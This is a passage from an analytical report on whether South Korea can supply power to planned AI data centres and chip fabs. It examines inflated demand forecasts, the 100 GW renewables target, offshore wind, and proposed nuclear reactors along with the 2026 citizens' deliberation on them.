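An application costs far less than a data centre, and a developer can apply at several sites and build at only one. Other applicants may want a connection mainly to raise the value of their land. Of the 67.4 GW, 39.9 GW had passed the first review, but only 7 GW had completed the full review. Some of the roughly 33 GW in between may never be built.

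Earlier applications give more reason for doubt. At the end of 2023, developers had asked for power for 732 new data centres by 2029, totalling 49.4 GW. Kim Dong-hyo reports that a KEPCO audit found that 67.7% of power-use notices, which companies file before applying for supply, were not genuine. That percentage can't be applied directly to the mega-projects, which have large developers and named regions, but it does show that applications are a poor guide to future consumption.

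Current rules require a developer to apply for a connection within a year of the assessment. But a new law on AI data centres exempts many sites outside the Seoul area from the assessment, and Choi Ho found no deadline for starting work in the law's draft implementing rules. Without one, a developer could hold scarce capacity while a competitor with customers waits.

Some critics doubt that South Korea needs so much computing. Kim Byung-kwon, who heads the Green Transition Institute, a climate think tank, told Son that domestic demand would not grow nearly this fast. He said SK and GS don't own enough processors to fill the planned data centres and probably intend to lease the buildings to foreign technology companies. Foreign tenants would weaken the claim that the data centres serve a national need, but they would use just as much electricity, so this would not undermine the forecast.

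At the August forum, Sung Won-gi, an emeritus professor at Kangwon National University, asked whether AI and chips were leading planners to overestimate demand again. According to Ryu, Park Wooyoung replied that the country needed storage and reliable carbon-free power as well as renewables, which did not address whether the forecast was too high. Kim Seung-hwan (2026), in *Government Says It Will Build 18.4 GW of Data Centres*, later cited experts who saw no confirmed demand for most of the projects, under a headline that called half the demand inflated.

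Kim Sung-whan, the minister, argued at the forum for planning early because a company can prepare a data centre in two or three years, but electricity infrastructure takes much longer. If the ministry waits for signed leases, the power may arrive years late. This is a good reason to start designing lines and securing routes early, but a weaker reason to build all the capacity before customers commit.

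The fall in AI-related shares in autumn 2026 made those commitments less certain. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. Both worries apply to the plan because its developers need outside money and probably foreign tenants.

Investors also feared that the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections would slow data-centre construction there. The news agency Newsis saw a possible opportunity for South Korea, since American companies that can't build at home may look abroad. But Bizhankook cites critics who think South Korea is trying to attract facilities that other advanced economies have begun to restrict because of their environmental impact.

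### Jobs, taxes and the "electricity hippo"

Even if the customers come, the host regions may gain little. The best evidence in Son's article comes from Virginia, which has about 14% of the world's data-centre capacity. A 2024 report by the state legislature found that the industry supported 74,000 jobs between 2021 and 2023. About 59,000 were in construction, and data centres directly employed only about 4,400 people.

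Food & Water Watch, a US campaign group critical of data centres, calculated that those in Virginia created one permanent job for every $13 million invested since 1990, and one for every $54 million from 2020 to 2025. At those rates, the 550 trillion won for the first stage would create roughly 30,000 or 7,000 permanent jobs. South Korean projects may differ, but even 30,000 is a small number for an investment equal to three-quarters of the annual national budget.

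Data centres may also bring in less tax revenue than hoped. Three in Goyang, a city near Seoul, pay about 800 million won a year in tax between them, according to a city council investigation reported by the news agency News1.

Residents also have to live with noise from cooling systems and diesel generators. Using satellite measurements, researchers from Cambridge and Nanyang Technological University found that land surface temperatures rose by an average of 2°C around more than 6,000 large data centres. Land can also warm when roofs and roads replace fields, so heat from servers may account for only part of the rise.

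Critics call data centres "electricity-eating hippos", a Korean expression for heavy power users. Minister Kim told News1 on 3 July that power use was not the only way to judge them. Kim conceded that they employ few people but described them as the brains of the AI age, with South Korean chips inside. Kim said South Korea should treat chips and data centres as practically one body, and should not sell the chips while refusing to host the machines that use them.

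The argument is stronger for fabs than for data centres. Samsung and SK hynix can sell memory to a data centre in Texas as easily as to one in Ulsan, so the country does not need to host data centres to benefit from their demand for chips. Younger South Korean companies that design AI processors have more to gain from data centres at home, because the government wants the new ones to give priority to domestic chips. Kim's answer also concerns the national economy, while the complaints about jobs, taxes and noise are local. Lim Jae-min of the Energy Transition Forum, a policy group, raised a broader objection at the August forum, arguing that before adding capacity for industry, the government should ask whether the new demand is necessary.

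### The choice of Honam

The fabs' location is politically sensitive because Honam votes heavily for Lee's Democratic Party. According to The Korea Times, conservative lawmakers argued that companies should choose their own factory sites, and doubted that the region had enough power, water, skilled workers and suppliers. Some warned that government intervention in corporate investment could undermine market principles. Lee's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, said the government was making sure companies had the infrastructure to invest at home rather than overseas.

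Honam's abundant solar power is a practical reason to choose the region, whatever part politics played. But Greater Seoul has more engineers and a larger network of suppliers. Private investment decisions will be a better test of the criticism than the June announcement, which came at a presidential event while the companies depended on the government for power, water and permits.

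## The target of 100 gigawatts of renewable capacity

To reach 100 GW by the end of 2030, South Korea has to build more renewable capacity in four and a half years than it has built in its history. The Korea Development Institute (KDI), a government-funded think tank, counted 39.1 GW in the first half of 2026, according to Hwang Won-hee's *100 GW of Renewables Hinges on Delivering the Power* (2026). Adding the remaining 60.9 GW requires about 6.8 GW every half-year, four times the average of 1.7 GW over the previous five and a half years. Wind power has to grow about ten times as fast as before.

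Other counts range from 37 to 42 GW. The 37 GW figure, from Lee Jun-hee's *220 GW by 2040* (2026), covers commercial plants in 2025. The 42 GW figure, from Sxcoal's *S Korea eyes 236 GW renewable buildout*, appears to include solar panels whose owners use the electricity themselves. Planners forecast those panels separately and expect to reach 100 GW without them, so 37 to 39 GW is the fairer starting point.

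### The pace of building

Solar installation has begun to speed up. Developers added 780 MW in the first quarter of 2024, 802 MW in the first quarter of 2025 and 1,087 MW in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Renewables Move Closer to Daily Life* (Lee Yu-beom, *Financial News*, 2026). At the rate of the first quarter of 2026, they would add about 4.3 GW of solar a year.

On 1 October Kim Sung-whan said that solar alone could add at least 10 GW a year from 2027, Lee Jun-hee reported. Adding 10 GW a year would be more than twice the rate of early 2026 but would still fall short of the target. If renewable capacity reaches 42 GW by the end of 2026, four years at that rate would bring it to 82 GW. The wind farms that planners expect by 2030 would add nearly 7 GW, bringing the total to about 89 GW. To reach 100 GW, solar would have to average almost 13 GW a year. Reaching the target early,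 as Kim still promised that month, would take an even higher rate.

The committee drafting the 12th Basic Plan presented a provisional outlook on 26 August. The table uses Sxcoal's figures for each source. "Other" is the remainder, mostly hydropower and biomass.

| Commercial capacity (GW) | Latest | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Solar | 31 | 86.7 | 122.2 | 155.3 |
| Onshore wind | 2.1 | 6.1 | 12 | 15.5 |
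| Offshore wind | 0.4 | 3.1 | 25 | 45 |
| Other | about 4 | about 4 | about 4 | about 4 |
| Total | about 37 | 100 | 163 | 220 |

The outlook's figure of 87 GW of solar in 2030 depends heavily on policy. Jo Sang-min, the committee member who presented the outlook, first ran a model based on available sites, costs and past growth, which produced 62 GW. Hwang Won-hee explains that Jo closed the gap by assuming that faster permits, grid improvements, local participation and the use of buildings and public land would bring installations forward by about 3.6 years. With 62 GW of solar and the outlook's figures for everything else, the country would have about 75 GW of renewable capacity in 2030. The 87 GW figure assumes that the government's measures will work, so it cannot be used as evidence that they will.

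### Where the panels would go

The ministry listed the sites in its first Renewable Energy Basic Plan, presented on 19 May. Large solar parks are to provide 12 GW, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Declares Major Shift to Renewable Energy, but Practical Limitations Remain Evident*. The locations include reclaimed land at Taean and Seosan on the west coast, the Siwha and Hwaong districts south-west of Seoul, Cheongpung Lake, former coal plants and a "Peace Solar Belt" near the border with North Korea. The government says these areas are close to large electricity users and have relatively more spare grid capacity.

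Another 44.2 GW is to come from smaller or less conventional sites: factory roofs, farmland, reservoirs, roads, railways, canals, schools and car parks. Together with the large parks, that makes 56.2 GW if the two totals don't overlap. The August outlook requires solar to grow by 55.7 GW, so almost all of this planned capacity has to be running by the end of 2030. Ordinary solar farms elsewhere could make up for some delays.

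Roofs avoid most disputes over land, but many of them are small. The government wants panels on more than 6,400 schools by 2030, starting with a trial at 552 schools this year. An earlier programme, which began in 2017, installed 119 MW at 1,433 schools, an average of 83 kW each. At that size, 6,400 schools would provide about 0.5 GW. The 1,500 public car parks in the government's plans would add 1.1 GW, according to the Asia Clean Energy Forum presentation. Factory roofs, farmland and reservoirs therefore have to supply most of the 44.2 GW.

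Lee Yu-beom reports that only 25.6% of the installations in the earlier school programme applied to have their surplus power credited against electricity bills, and much of the other installations' surplus was wasted. Installation costs ranged from 540,000 won to 30 million won per kilowatt, and no ministry tracked output. Central monitoring and a maintenance budget would solve much of these problems. Putting panels on markets is harder, because many have old buildings that may not bear the weight and small traders who can't easily arrange loans and permits.

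Builders can mount solar panels over farmland on tall frames, spaced so that crops still get light and machinery can pass underneath. The Assembly has passed a law to support this, but Shin & Kim's *First Renewable Energy Basic Plan Announced* (2026) notes that only farmers and similar applicants qualify, and suggests that commercial developers look at factories and reservoirs instead. The restriction keeps the income in farming communities but probably slows growth, since a large developer can finance dozens of projects at once.

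Reservoirs could hold nearly 11 GW of floating solar panels if the panels covered 40% of each reservoir, according to *South Korea seeks to triple renewables*, an analysis by Ewen, Rangelova and colleagues for the energy research groups Ember and Global Energy Monitor. The state-owned Korea Rural Community Corporation aims for 3 GW on farm reservoirs by 2030.

The government hopes to reduce local opposition to solar projects through its "solar income village" scheme, which lets communities share the proceeds from nearby panels. The Asia Clean Energy Forum presentation gives a goal of more than 500 villages a year. Five years at that rate would reach about 2,500 of the country's 38,000 rural villages, or 7%, so most solar projects will still need other ways to win consent.

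National limits on setback rules could open up much more land. The amended renewable energy law bans such rules in principle and leaves the exceptions to a decree. The ministry's August draft would ban minimum distances from roads and cap those from homes at 200 metres, starting in September. The excluded area grows with the square of the distance, so a 500-metre rule excludes about 79 hectares around an isolated house, while a 200-metre rule excludes about 13. But Sxcoal reports that the new solar forecast must wait for the 13th Basic Plan because recalculating it and checking it against the grid will take too long.

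### From certificates to long-term contracts

Since 2012 South Korea has supported renewables mainly through the Renewable Portfolio Standard, which requires large generators to supply a share of their electricity from renewable sources. That share has risen from 2% to 15% in 2026. Generators can build their own solar and wind farms or buy certificates from producers who have. A solar farm that sells on the open market therefore earns income from both its electricity, at the wholesale price, and its certificates. Both prices fluctuate, so lenders charge more for the risk. If the electricity price falls from 100 to 80 won per kilowatt-hour and the certificate price falls from 60 to 40, the farm's income drops by a quarter even if it generates the same amount of electricity.

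*Bottlenecks to renewable energy integration in South Korea* (2025), by the energy finance research institute IEEFA, argues that the system encourages generators to buy certificates instead of building plants, which raises costs and reduces investment. Kim Hyun-gu's *28 Trillion Won in Renewable Subsidies* (Newspim, 2026) reports that the country has spent about 28 trillion won on renewable subsidies since 2012, and that KDI found the benefits to be only just above the costs.

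The replacement is due to start in January 2027. Under the system described in Asia Business Daily's *The Era of the Renewable Energy Spot Market Ends*, the government would set a target in gigawatts and hold auctions in which developers compete for long-term, fixed-price contracts. The ceiling on bids would fall over time. Small solar and wind operators would compete in separate auctions, and holders of existing certificates could keep trading them for three years. The Assembly's climate committee approved the necessary amendment on 19 May, and Lee Jun-hee counts the reform as part of the institutional groundwork laid in the ministry's first year.

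Some civic groups fear that the change demands too little of private generators, because it reduces their legal duty to "target management". Shin & Kim describe a stricter version, in which generators must still meet capacity targets and can count only plants they build themselves, alone or in joint ventures. The groups' objection will be much weaker if the final rules include penalties for missing those targets.

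A fixed price should make loans cheaper, but the government wants steep price cuts as well as much faster building. Solar contracts now pay about 150 won per kilowatt-hour, and the target is less than 100 won by 2030 and less than 80 won by 2035. Asia Business Daily reports that the government puts South Korean prices at 2.2 times the world average for solar and 3.2 times for onshore wind. The government blames permits, certificate prices and the cost of winning local acceptance. Contracts can remove the certificate risk, but developers who still spend years on permits may not bid below a low price ceiling. If too few developers bid, the country would have too little capacity, even if the contracts it signed were cheap.

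Cheap Chinese panels would help lower the price but would not further the ministry's hopes for domestic industry. South Korean modules' share of installations fell from 72.5% in 2018 to 41.6% in 2025.

State lending could reduce the cost of capital further. Yi reports that the October green transformation strategy includes 790 trillion won of climate finance from five state-run financial institutions and 200 trillion won of government spending. At least 70% of the climate finance is for small and medium-sized businesses, which include many solar developers. Steelmakers, battery producers and other industries will compete for the same money.

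### Offshore wind

South Korea had only about 0.4 GW of offshore wind in operation in August 2026. Ewen and colleagues found another 11.3 GW planned for completion by 2030, close to the official target of 10.5 GW, but the forecast in the August outlook is only 3.1 GW by then. The lower figure is more believable because wind projects generally take more than four years to develop, so any that will run by 2030 should already be well advanced.

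Hwang Won-hee notes that after receiving a licence to generate electricity, a project still needs surveys of wind and seabed, talks with fishing communities, and environmental, military and shipping reviews. The military reviews projects because turbines can obstruct radar or produce false echoes. The licensed total alone gives little indication of how many turbines will eventually operate, so Hwang argues that the public also needs to know each project's permit stage and expected completion date to judge the forecast of 45 GW by 2040.

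Until the special act took effect in March 2026, developers picked their own sites and then sought consent from one authority after another, often discovering a conflict with fishing or defence after years of work. The government now designates zones and leads their development, and the ministry is preparing a schedule of auctions up to 2035, according to Shin & Kim. If officials settle the conflicts before the auction, bidders face less risk and can offer lower prices. But the first zones still have to go through selection, consultation, auction and construction, so the act can do little to help meet the 2030 target.

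Even with permits, developers need somewhere to assemble the turbines. Shin & Kim report that only two ports can support offshore wind, and that the ministry wants enough port capacity for 4 GW a year by 2030. Growing from 3.1 GW in 2030 to 25 GW in 2035, as in the outlook, would require slightly more, an average of 4.4 GW a year, or about 290 turbines of 15 MW each. The government also hopes to have two ships that can install turbines of this size before 2030, and at least six later. Six ships would each have to install nearly one turbine a week, including during the months of rough weather.

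The last obstacle is money. Offshore wind contracts cost about 330 won per kilowatt-hour, more than twice the price of solar, and foreign developers have pulled back from the market. The ministry plans loans and guarantees for early projects, and it wants several wind farms to share one connection to the shore. A special company would build the shared link, have the power to acquire land, and handle residents' complaints, according to Asia Business Daily. Shin & Kim noted in June that the ministry had not yet published a schedule for these links.

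Onshore wind has fewer engineering problems but takes almost as long. The ministry wants to drop the requirement for measuring masts, simplify environmental reviews and guarantee up to 70% of project loans. It aims to limit the preparation period to six years or less. A developer who starts now and takes six years will finish preparing in 2032, so the 4 GW of growth by 2030 has to come almost entirely from existing projects.

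The delays could reduce electricity generation even if the country reaches 100 GW by replacing the 7.4 GW of offshore wind missing from the outlook with solar. A gigawatt of offshore wind might produce about 3.1 TWh a year, assuming a capacity factor of 35%, while a gigawatt of solar might produce about 1.3 TWh at 15%. The substitution would therefore reduce annual generation by about 13 TWh.

### What 100 GW would generate

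Park Wooyoung estimated that 100 GW of solar and wind would generate about 150 TWh a year, which is 17% of the 876 TWh that the same capacity would produce at full power all year. Asia Business Daily reported that Park compared this estimate with the roughly 260 TWh of new demand and concluded that renewables alone could not meet that demand.

The comparison overstates how much of the new demand renewables would meet, because existing users already consume part of the 150 TWh. At the same capacity factor, the 37 GW in place in 2025 produces about 55 TWh. The other 63 GW would add about 95 TWh, a little over a third of the new demand. That leaves a gap of about 165 TWh, compared with 110 TWh if all 150 TWh were counted toward the new demand.

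With the capacity factors assumed for solar and offshore wind above, the country could cover 165 TWh in several ways:

| Source of the additional 165 TWh a year | Solar (GW) | Offshore wind (GW) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Solar only | 126 | 0 |
| Half the energy from each | 63 | 27 |
| Offshore wind only | 0 | 54 |

All of this would be in addition to the 100 GW. The planners want so much offshore wind despite its price because it needs less than half as much capacity as solar to generate the same amount of electricity, and it also produces at night.

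The comparison is also too harsh in one respect. The 100 GW is a target for 2030, but Park expects the data centres to reach full demand by 2035 and the chip clusters by 2041. The August outlook puts renewable capacity at 163 GW in 2035 and 220 GW in 2040. At Park's capacity factor, the 2035 capacity would produce about 190 TWh a year more than in 2025. In annual terms, that would cover all the data centres' demand and about half the chip clusters' eventual demand. The 2040 capacity would add about 275 TWh a year over 2025, slightly more than their combined demand of 260 TWh. Actual output would probably be higher, since offshore wind's share is to grow.

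But the government also plans to close all 60 coal plants by 2040, according to PV Tech's *South Korea to almost triple renewable energy capacity to 100GW by 2030*. Coal produced around 170 TWh in 2025. If data centres and fabs take nearly all the additional renewable output, nuclear power or gas has to replace the coal.

A study by the research group PLANIT for Greenpeace and a network of campaigners suggests that gas could meet the demand. With coal gone and 30 GW of added demand, gas generation in PLANIT's model reached 224 TWh, against 44 TWh without the added demand, Jeong reported in September. Emissions from power generation came to about 90 million tonnes, 1.6 times what the country's climate target allows. The researchers also removed a limit that had kept gas plants below 15% of their potential output, so the added demand alone doesn't explain the fivefold increase. But without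 the limit, the cheapest system in the model included gas, and real power companies will face a similar choice about gas unless the government restricts its use.

### Whether South Korea can reach 100 GW

Ewen and colleagues make the most detailed case that South Korea can reach 100 GW. They calculated that the country would have 92 GW in 2030 if solar kept its average growth rate from 2020 to 2025 and all the planned wind farms opened. Solar would add 40.5 GW, three-quarters of it in small installations, and wind would add 14.4 GW. Floating solar panels, solar on farmland and in villages, and faster construction of offshore wind farms could provide the remaining 8 GW. They also quote Song Yonghyun, chief technology officer of the South Korean energy think tank NEXT group, who said the country should deploy its technology, expertise and capital at scale, and that preparing the grid mattered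 as much as building the plants.

The wind figure looks too high. Using the August outlook's 6.7 GW of growth instead lowers the total from 92 to about 84 GW. The solar assumption is also demanding, because a constant percentage growth rate requires developers to install more every year. Global Energy Monitor was tracking only 1.1 GW of large solar projects. Small installations can go from plan to operation much faster than large ones, so a short list of projects is less of a concern for them than it would be for wind.

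Some environmental groups that want more renewables also doubt that the target can be met. In January, Solutions for Our Climate, a South Korean climate group, said the target would be hard to reach in a centrally designed electricity market and called for more local generation and trading, according to Asia Business Daily's *100GW Renewable Energy Target Unattainable Under Current System*. In *Solving the Renewable Energy Disconnect*, the group argues for giving renewables priority in grid connection. The ministry has accepted part of this criticism. It has recovered 7.9 GW of unused grid capacity for other projects, according to Shin, and on 29 September it announced a redesign of the grid for more than 100 GW of renewables, according to Enerdata's *South Korea plans to accommodate over 100 GW of renewable energy* (2026).

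The Green Transition Institute approved of the May plan's direction but wanted more detail on funding and storage, and a larger role for the public sector and local governments. KDI concludes that subsidy reform, grid expansion and better financing must happen together. Neither sees a shortage of sunlight or technology as the main problem, so they disagree with Ewen and colleagues mostly about how quickly institutions can change.

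The government's record supports doubts about the target. Its previous plan aimed for renewables to supply 11.4% of generation in 2024, but they supplied only 9.1%, Asia Business Daily reports. The official figure for that year, 10.6%, presumably uses a wider definition. The new plan is more specific about sites and comes with legal reforms that earlier plans lacked, but most of those reforms are too recent to show up in construction figures.

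The calculations above give 75 GW in 2030 if solar follows Jo's model, 84 GW with the corrected version of Ewen and colleagues' estimate, and 89 GW if Kim's 10 GW a year begins on time. A shortfall of 11 to 25 GW would reduce renewable generation by about 17 to 38 TWh a year. That would be serious for the climate target but modest next to 260 TWh of new demand, most of which would arrive after 2030. For the data centres and fabs, the annual rate of building matters more than exactly when capacity reaches 100 GW. The outlook requires nearly 13 GW a year from 2030 to 2035 and more than 11 GW a year over the next five years, and South Korea has never built at close to either rate.

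## New nuclear reactors and the public deliberation on them

The 11th Basic Plan adds two large reactors totaling 2.8 GW, due in 2037 and 2038, and 0.7 GW of SMRs by 2035. President Lee had questioned the value of policies that take more than a decade to produce results, but Kim Sung-whan confirmed the reactors in January 2026. Kim said relying entirely on renewables would be ideal, but that an isolated grid made this extremely difficult (Tracey, 2026, *South Korea targets two new nuclear reactors*).

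Gallup Korea and Realmeter had surveyed 3,024 people for the ministry that month. Of the respondents, 89.5% considered nuclear power necessary, and 69.6% wanted the government to build the reactors in the 11th plan. The survey came five months before the mega-projects and covered reactors already in the plan, so it is weak evidence of support for building more.

### The reactors already planned

Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power invited bids to host the new plants. In June it chose Yeongdeok, on the east coast, as the candidate site for the two large reactors, and Gijang, a coastal county in Busan, for the SMR, according to The Korea Times' *Chip fabs, AI data centers put Korea's nuclear policy back in focus* (2026). The company is also building four large reactors from earlier plans.

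The table gives the annual output of each group at a capacity factor of 83%, the average for South Korea's reactors in 2024.

| Reactors | Capacity (GW) | Status | Target date | Annual output (TWh) |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| Saeul 3 and 4 | 2.8 | Under construction | 2027 and 2028 | 20 |
| Shin Hanul 3 and 4 | 2.8 | Under construction | 2032 and 2033 | 20 |
| Gijang SMR | 0.7 | Candidate site | 2035 | 5 |
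| Two reactors at Yeongdeok | 2.8 | Candidate site | 2037 and 2038 | 20 |
| Two more each at Hanbit and Saeul | 5.6 | Proposal | None | 41 |

Park Wooyoung expects the data centres to use 121 TWh a year by 2035. The SMR would supply about 4% of that, and the SMR and the Yeongdeok reactors together would supply 21%. The four reactors under construction would add 41 TWh, but planners were already counting on them before the mega-projects. Supplying all 121 TWh would take 12 large reactors.

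The planned reactors would cover a larger share of data centres' demand under a lower forecast. Kim Gyu-nam reported in the weekly *Hankyoreh 21* that the committee drafting the 12th plan included only 11.9 GW of data centres in its August forecast for 2040. At Park's load factor of 75%, those data centres would use about 78 TWh a year, and the 3.5 GW planned at Yeongdeok and Gijang would supply a third of that.

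Actual output may be lower than the table suggests. The ministry wants reactors to vary their output more to make room for solar power at midday. If this reduced their capacity factor to 70%, the 3.5 GW would produce 21 TWh instead of 25. The reactors would cost almost as much to build and run, so each unit of electricity would cost more.

### The proposal for four more reactors

The mega-projects reopened the question of building more reactors within days. On 29 June, presidential chief of staff Kang Hoon-sik said the government would look for ways to build nuclear plants faster. In early July, Kim said that the Hanbit plant in Honam and the Saeul plant in Ulsan each had room for two more reactors. Nam (2026) reports in *Gov't rush on new nuclear power plants for chip cluster unrealistic* that Kim called for a quick review, arguing that chip plants need a stable power supply around the clock,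 which renewables alone would struggle to provide.

The case for Hanbit is based on a regional power shortfall. The four Honam fabs need 6.3 GW, and the ministry estimates that the region has 3 to 5 GW of spare generating capacity. That leaves a gap of 1.3 to 3.3 GW, or roughly two large reactors. If the region has 5 GW to spare, a single reactor would nearly close the gap. The two reactors at Saeul, on the other side of the country, would mainly serve other users.

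Kim's tone had changed by the August briefing, which left the decision on additional reactors to public deliberation. Vice Industry Minister Moon Shin-hak had said in July that the government could rely on renewables, gas and storage at first and add more nuclear power in the longer term. Moon's sequence is realistic, but the first data centres and fabs would open without the reactors the government was considering for them.

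### How long a reactor takes

Officials have given very different construction times. Kim suggested about seven years if suitable sites are available, and Kang said a plant normally takes nine or ten. The 11th Basic Plan allows 13 years and 11 months.

Part of the difference comes from when they start counting. At Yeongdeok, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power expects to complete environmental assessments by 2029, obtain construction permits in the early 2030s, pour the first concrete from 2031 and finish in 2037 and 2038. Construction would therefore take six or seven years, close to Kim's figure. Building next to existing reactors saves the time of finding a site, but the company still needs environmental assessments and a safety licence.

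Past reactors have taken longer than the official schedule allows for the new ones. Kim Gyu-nam compiled the dates for the last six APR1400 reactors, the South Korean design that the new plants would also use.

| Reactor | Entered a Basic Plan | Original target | Completion | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Saeul 1 | August 2002 | September 2010 | December 2016 | 14 years 4 months |
| Saeul 2 | August 2002 | September 2011 | August 2019 | 17 years |
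| Shin Hanul 1 | December 2006 | December 2015 | December 2022 | 16 years |
| Shin Hanul 2 | December 2006 | December 2016 | April 2024 | 17 years 4 months |
| Saeul 3 | December 2008 | December 2018 | First half of 2027 (target) | At least 18 years |
| Saeul 4 | December 2008 | December 2019 | First half of 2028 (target) | At least 19 years |

The average is already more than 16 years and 9 months, and will reach about 17 years if the last two reactors meet their current targets. Saeul 1 and 2 were delayed because the company had to replace cables whose test certificates suppliers had forged. After the 2016 Gyeongju earthquake, regulators tightened seismic standards for Saeul 3 and 4 and reassessed the safety of the Shin Hanul site. Shorter working hours and new environmental rules caused further delays. A future project may avoid all of these problems, but one that takes 15 years is likely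 to meet others.

If the government approved another reactor in January 2027, the reactor would start operating in early 2034 by Kim's estimate, in 2036 or 2037 by Kang's, in December 2040 on the official schedule, or in October 2043 at the average pace of the last six reactors. The government wants the first data centres to open by 2029, all four Honam fabs by mid-2030 and the remaining data centres by 2035. A new reactor would be operating before the last data centres are due only if Kim's estimate is right.

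A late reactor could still be useful. The APR1400 has a design life of 60 years, and the fabs will probably need power for decades. If gas plants supply them at first, reactors could replace some of that gas in the 2040s. But a late reactor doesn't help the ministry supply carbon-free electricity when the new buildings open.

### Small reactors and their fuel

SMRs might shorten the delay, since factories can build large parts of them while workers prepare the site. The Gijang plant is due nine years after the company chose the location, compared with nearly 14 years for a large reactor. That shorter schedule is untested in South Korea, which has built many large reactors but never a commercial SMR.

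The domestic design, the i-SMR, produces about 170 MW per unit, so a 0.7 GW plant would need four. Supplying the data centres would take 24 plants of this size. The nuclear regulator has to approve the design, then construction at Gijang and finally operation. A delay at any stage would push the plant past 2035. An earlier South Korean design, SMART, received approval in 2012, but nobody has built one.

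Fuel supply is a greater problem for some SMRs than for others. Water-cooled designs such as the i-SMR can use ordinary reactor fuel, in which less than 5% of the uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. Many designs with other coolants need uranium with between 5% and 20% uranium-235, called high-assay low-enriched uranium. Few companies produce it, and Russia was long the only commercial supplier. Fuel supply is therefore unlikely to delay the Gijang plant, but it would limit any plan to order more advanced foreign designs for data centres.

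### Spent fuel and local consent

Spent fuel remains hot and highly radioactive, so operators keep it under water in pools beside the reactor. In March 2026 the pools at Hanbit were more than 85% full, and those of units 3 and 4 were more than 90% full. Nam reports that they will run out of space by 2030 at the current pace. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power began designing an interim storage facility at Hanbit in 2023, but local opposition delayed it, and public consultation started only in late June 2026.

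New reactors would have their own pools for used fuel, so the lack of storage space doesn't physically prevent the company from building them. The immediate danger is to the existing Hanbit plant, because a reactor that cannot unload its used fuel eventually has to stop. Hanbit has a capacity of 6 GW and would produce about 44 TWh a year at the average capacity factor, slightly more than the four proposed reactors combined. Completing the storage facility on time would therefore do more for supply in the early 2030s than approving new reactors.

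The two questions are harder to separate politically. Residents near Hanbit who agree to storage for the existing reactors may find that the government also wants to store fuel from two more. On 6 July, a coalition of anti-nuclear groups from Gwangju and South Jeolla rallied in Gwangju against the proposal. The Yeongdeok and Gijang projects have a better start because the local governments bid for them, although a bid does not show that every resident agrees. Industry officials told Nam that opposition to power lines and fuel storage could be a bigger challenge than construction time.

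### The cost of changing course

South Korean nuclear policy has moved from expansion to a phase-out and back in about ten years. *Nuclear Industry Shaken by Abrupt Policy Changes* (Jeong Ho-young, 2026) reports figures from the industry's association showing that suppliers' sales fell from 5.5 trillion won in 2016 to 3.9 trillion won in 2021. Over the same period, investment fell by more than half and employment fell from 22,355 to 18,725. By 2024 sales and investment had passed their 2016 levels, but employment was still 7.6% lower, which suggests that skilled workers return more slowly than money does.

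Jeong Ho-young also estimates that halting construction of Shin Kori 5 and 6, now called Saeul 3 and 4, cost about 100 billion won in compensation and interest. Delays raised the reactors' construction costs by nearly 1.2 trillion won. Only part of this increase can be due to the halt, since stricter seismic standards and other rules also slowed the work.

Supporters of nuclear power use these losses to argue for a stable programme. The losses are also a reason not to approve too many reactors at once. If the data centres fail to attract customers, a later government may cancel reactors after suppliers have hired staff and bought equipment to build them. South Korean presidents serve a single five-year term, so a reactor approved in 2027 on the official schedule would need the support of at least three more presidents.

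### How the deliberation works

Work on the two Shin Kori reactors stopped in 2017, when the government asked a citizens' panel whether to finish them. The panel recommended finishing them. According to Kim Seung-hwan, this and two other public deliberations on nuclear matters led to complaints about overreach and one-sided participation, and to a chair's resignation. In September 2026 the government announced a fourth deliberation, lasting three months, on the role of nuclear power in the 12th Basic Plan.

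The climate ministry launched a deliberation commission on 2 October. The commission will collect opinions online and from a panel of 300 citizens, and the ministry will take the result into account in the plan, Seoul Shinmun reported. This does not commit the government to following the result.

A committee of nine experts helps prepare the panel's reading material. Three favour expanding nuclear power, three favour reducing it and three are neutral. According to Song's *Nuclear Deliberation Falters* (2026), environmental groups refused to nominate members because they considered the process a formality to justify more reactors, so the commission itself chose the experts for their side.

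On 22 October the commission said it would ask the panel for upper and lower limits on nuclear power's share of generation, instead of a vote for or against expansion (Kim Eun-jae of the daily *Segye Ilbo* reported the decision). This partly answers the environmental groups, since the panel can choose a low range, and it gives planners more information than a yes-or-no vote. But a share means little without a forecast of total demand. A 30% share is 210 TWh if the total is 700 TWh and 285 TWh if it is 950 TWh, a difference equal to the annual output of about seven large reactors.

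### The walkout and the return

The commission first proposed discussing nuclear power's share in both 2040 and 2050. The experts who favour expanding nuclear power agreed, but those who favour reducing it objected that nobody had the data to forecast demand in 2050. The commission then dropped the request for a 2050 figure.

On 23 November the three pro-expansion experts suspended their participation: Jeong Beom-jin of Kyung Hee University, Jeong Yong-hoon of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, and Choi Sung-yeol of Seoul National University. They said they would return only if the panel was asked about nuclear power's share in 2050. They also objected that the commission had ruled out other policies by treating the expansion of renewables and an earlier government's carbon-neutrality plan as fixed.

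Two days later, the commission had to replace its first public debate with a briefing. Kim Eun-jae reported that neutral experts presented both sides' arguments for about three hours but couldn't give clear answers to citizens' questions. The event began at 8:30 a.m., many of the 100 seats were empty, and only about 100 people watched online. Choi Kyung-sook of the Korea Federation for Environmental Movements told Ok Gi-won of the *Hankyoreh* newspaper that the briefing offered little beyond existing press coverage and that commission members avoided questions to stay neutral.

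The commission replied that the process could continue without the three experts, whose job was to explain one side's position, not to run the deliberation. Procedurally it could, but a neutral expert has less reason than they did to look for weaknesses in the other side's case. The panel also had little time to find those weaknesses itself, because the commission began sending out the 208-page booklet only about two weeks before the panel's main session on 11–13 December.

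The commission offered a compromise. It would ask for a numerical share for 2040, but for later years it would ask only whether nuclear power should expand, stay the same or shrink. Han Yong-soo, a columnist for the newspaper *Metro*, wrote that experts could still present forecasts for 2050 if they supplied evidence and the other side could respond. On 8 December, Kim Eun-jae reported that the pro-expansion experts had decided to return, so the panel was likely to hear from all three groups.

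### Why 2040 or 2050 matters

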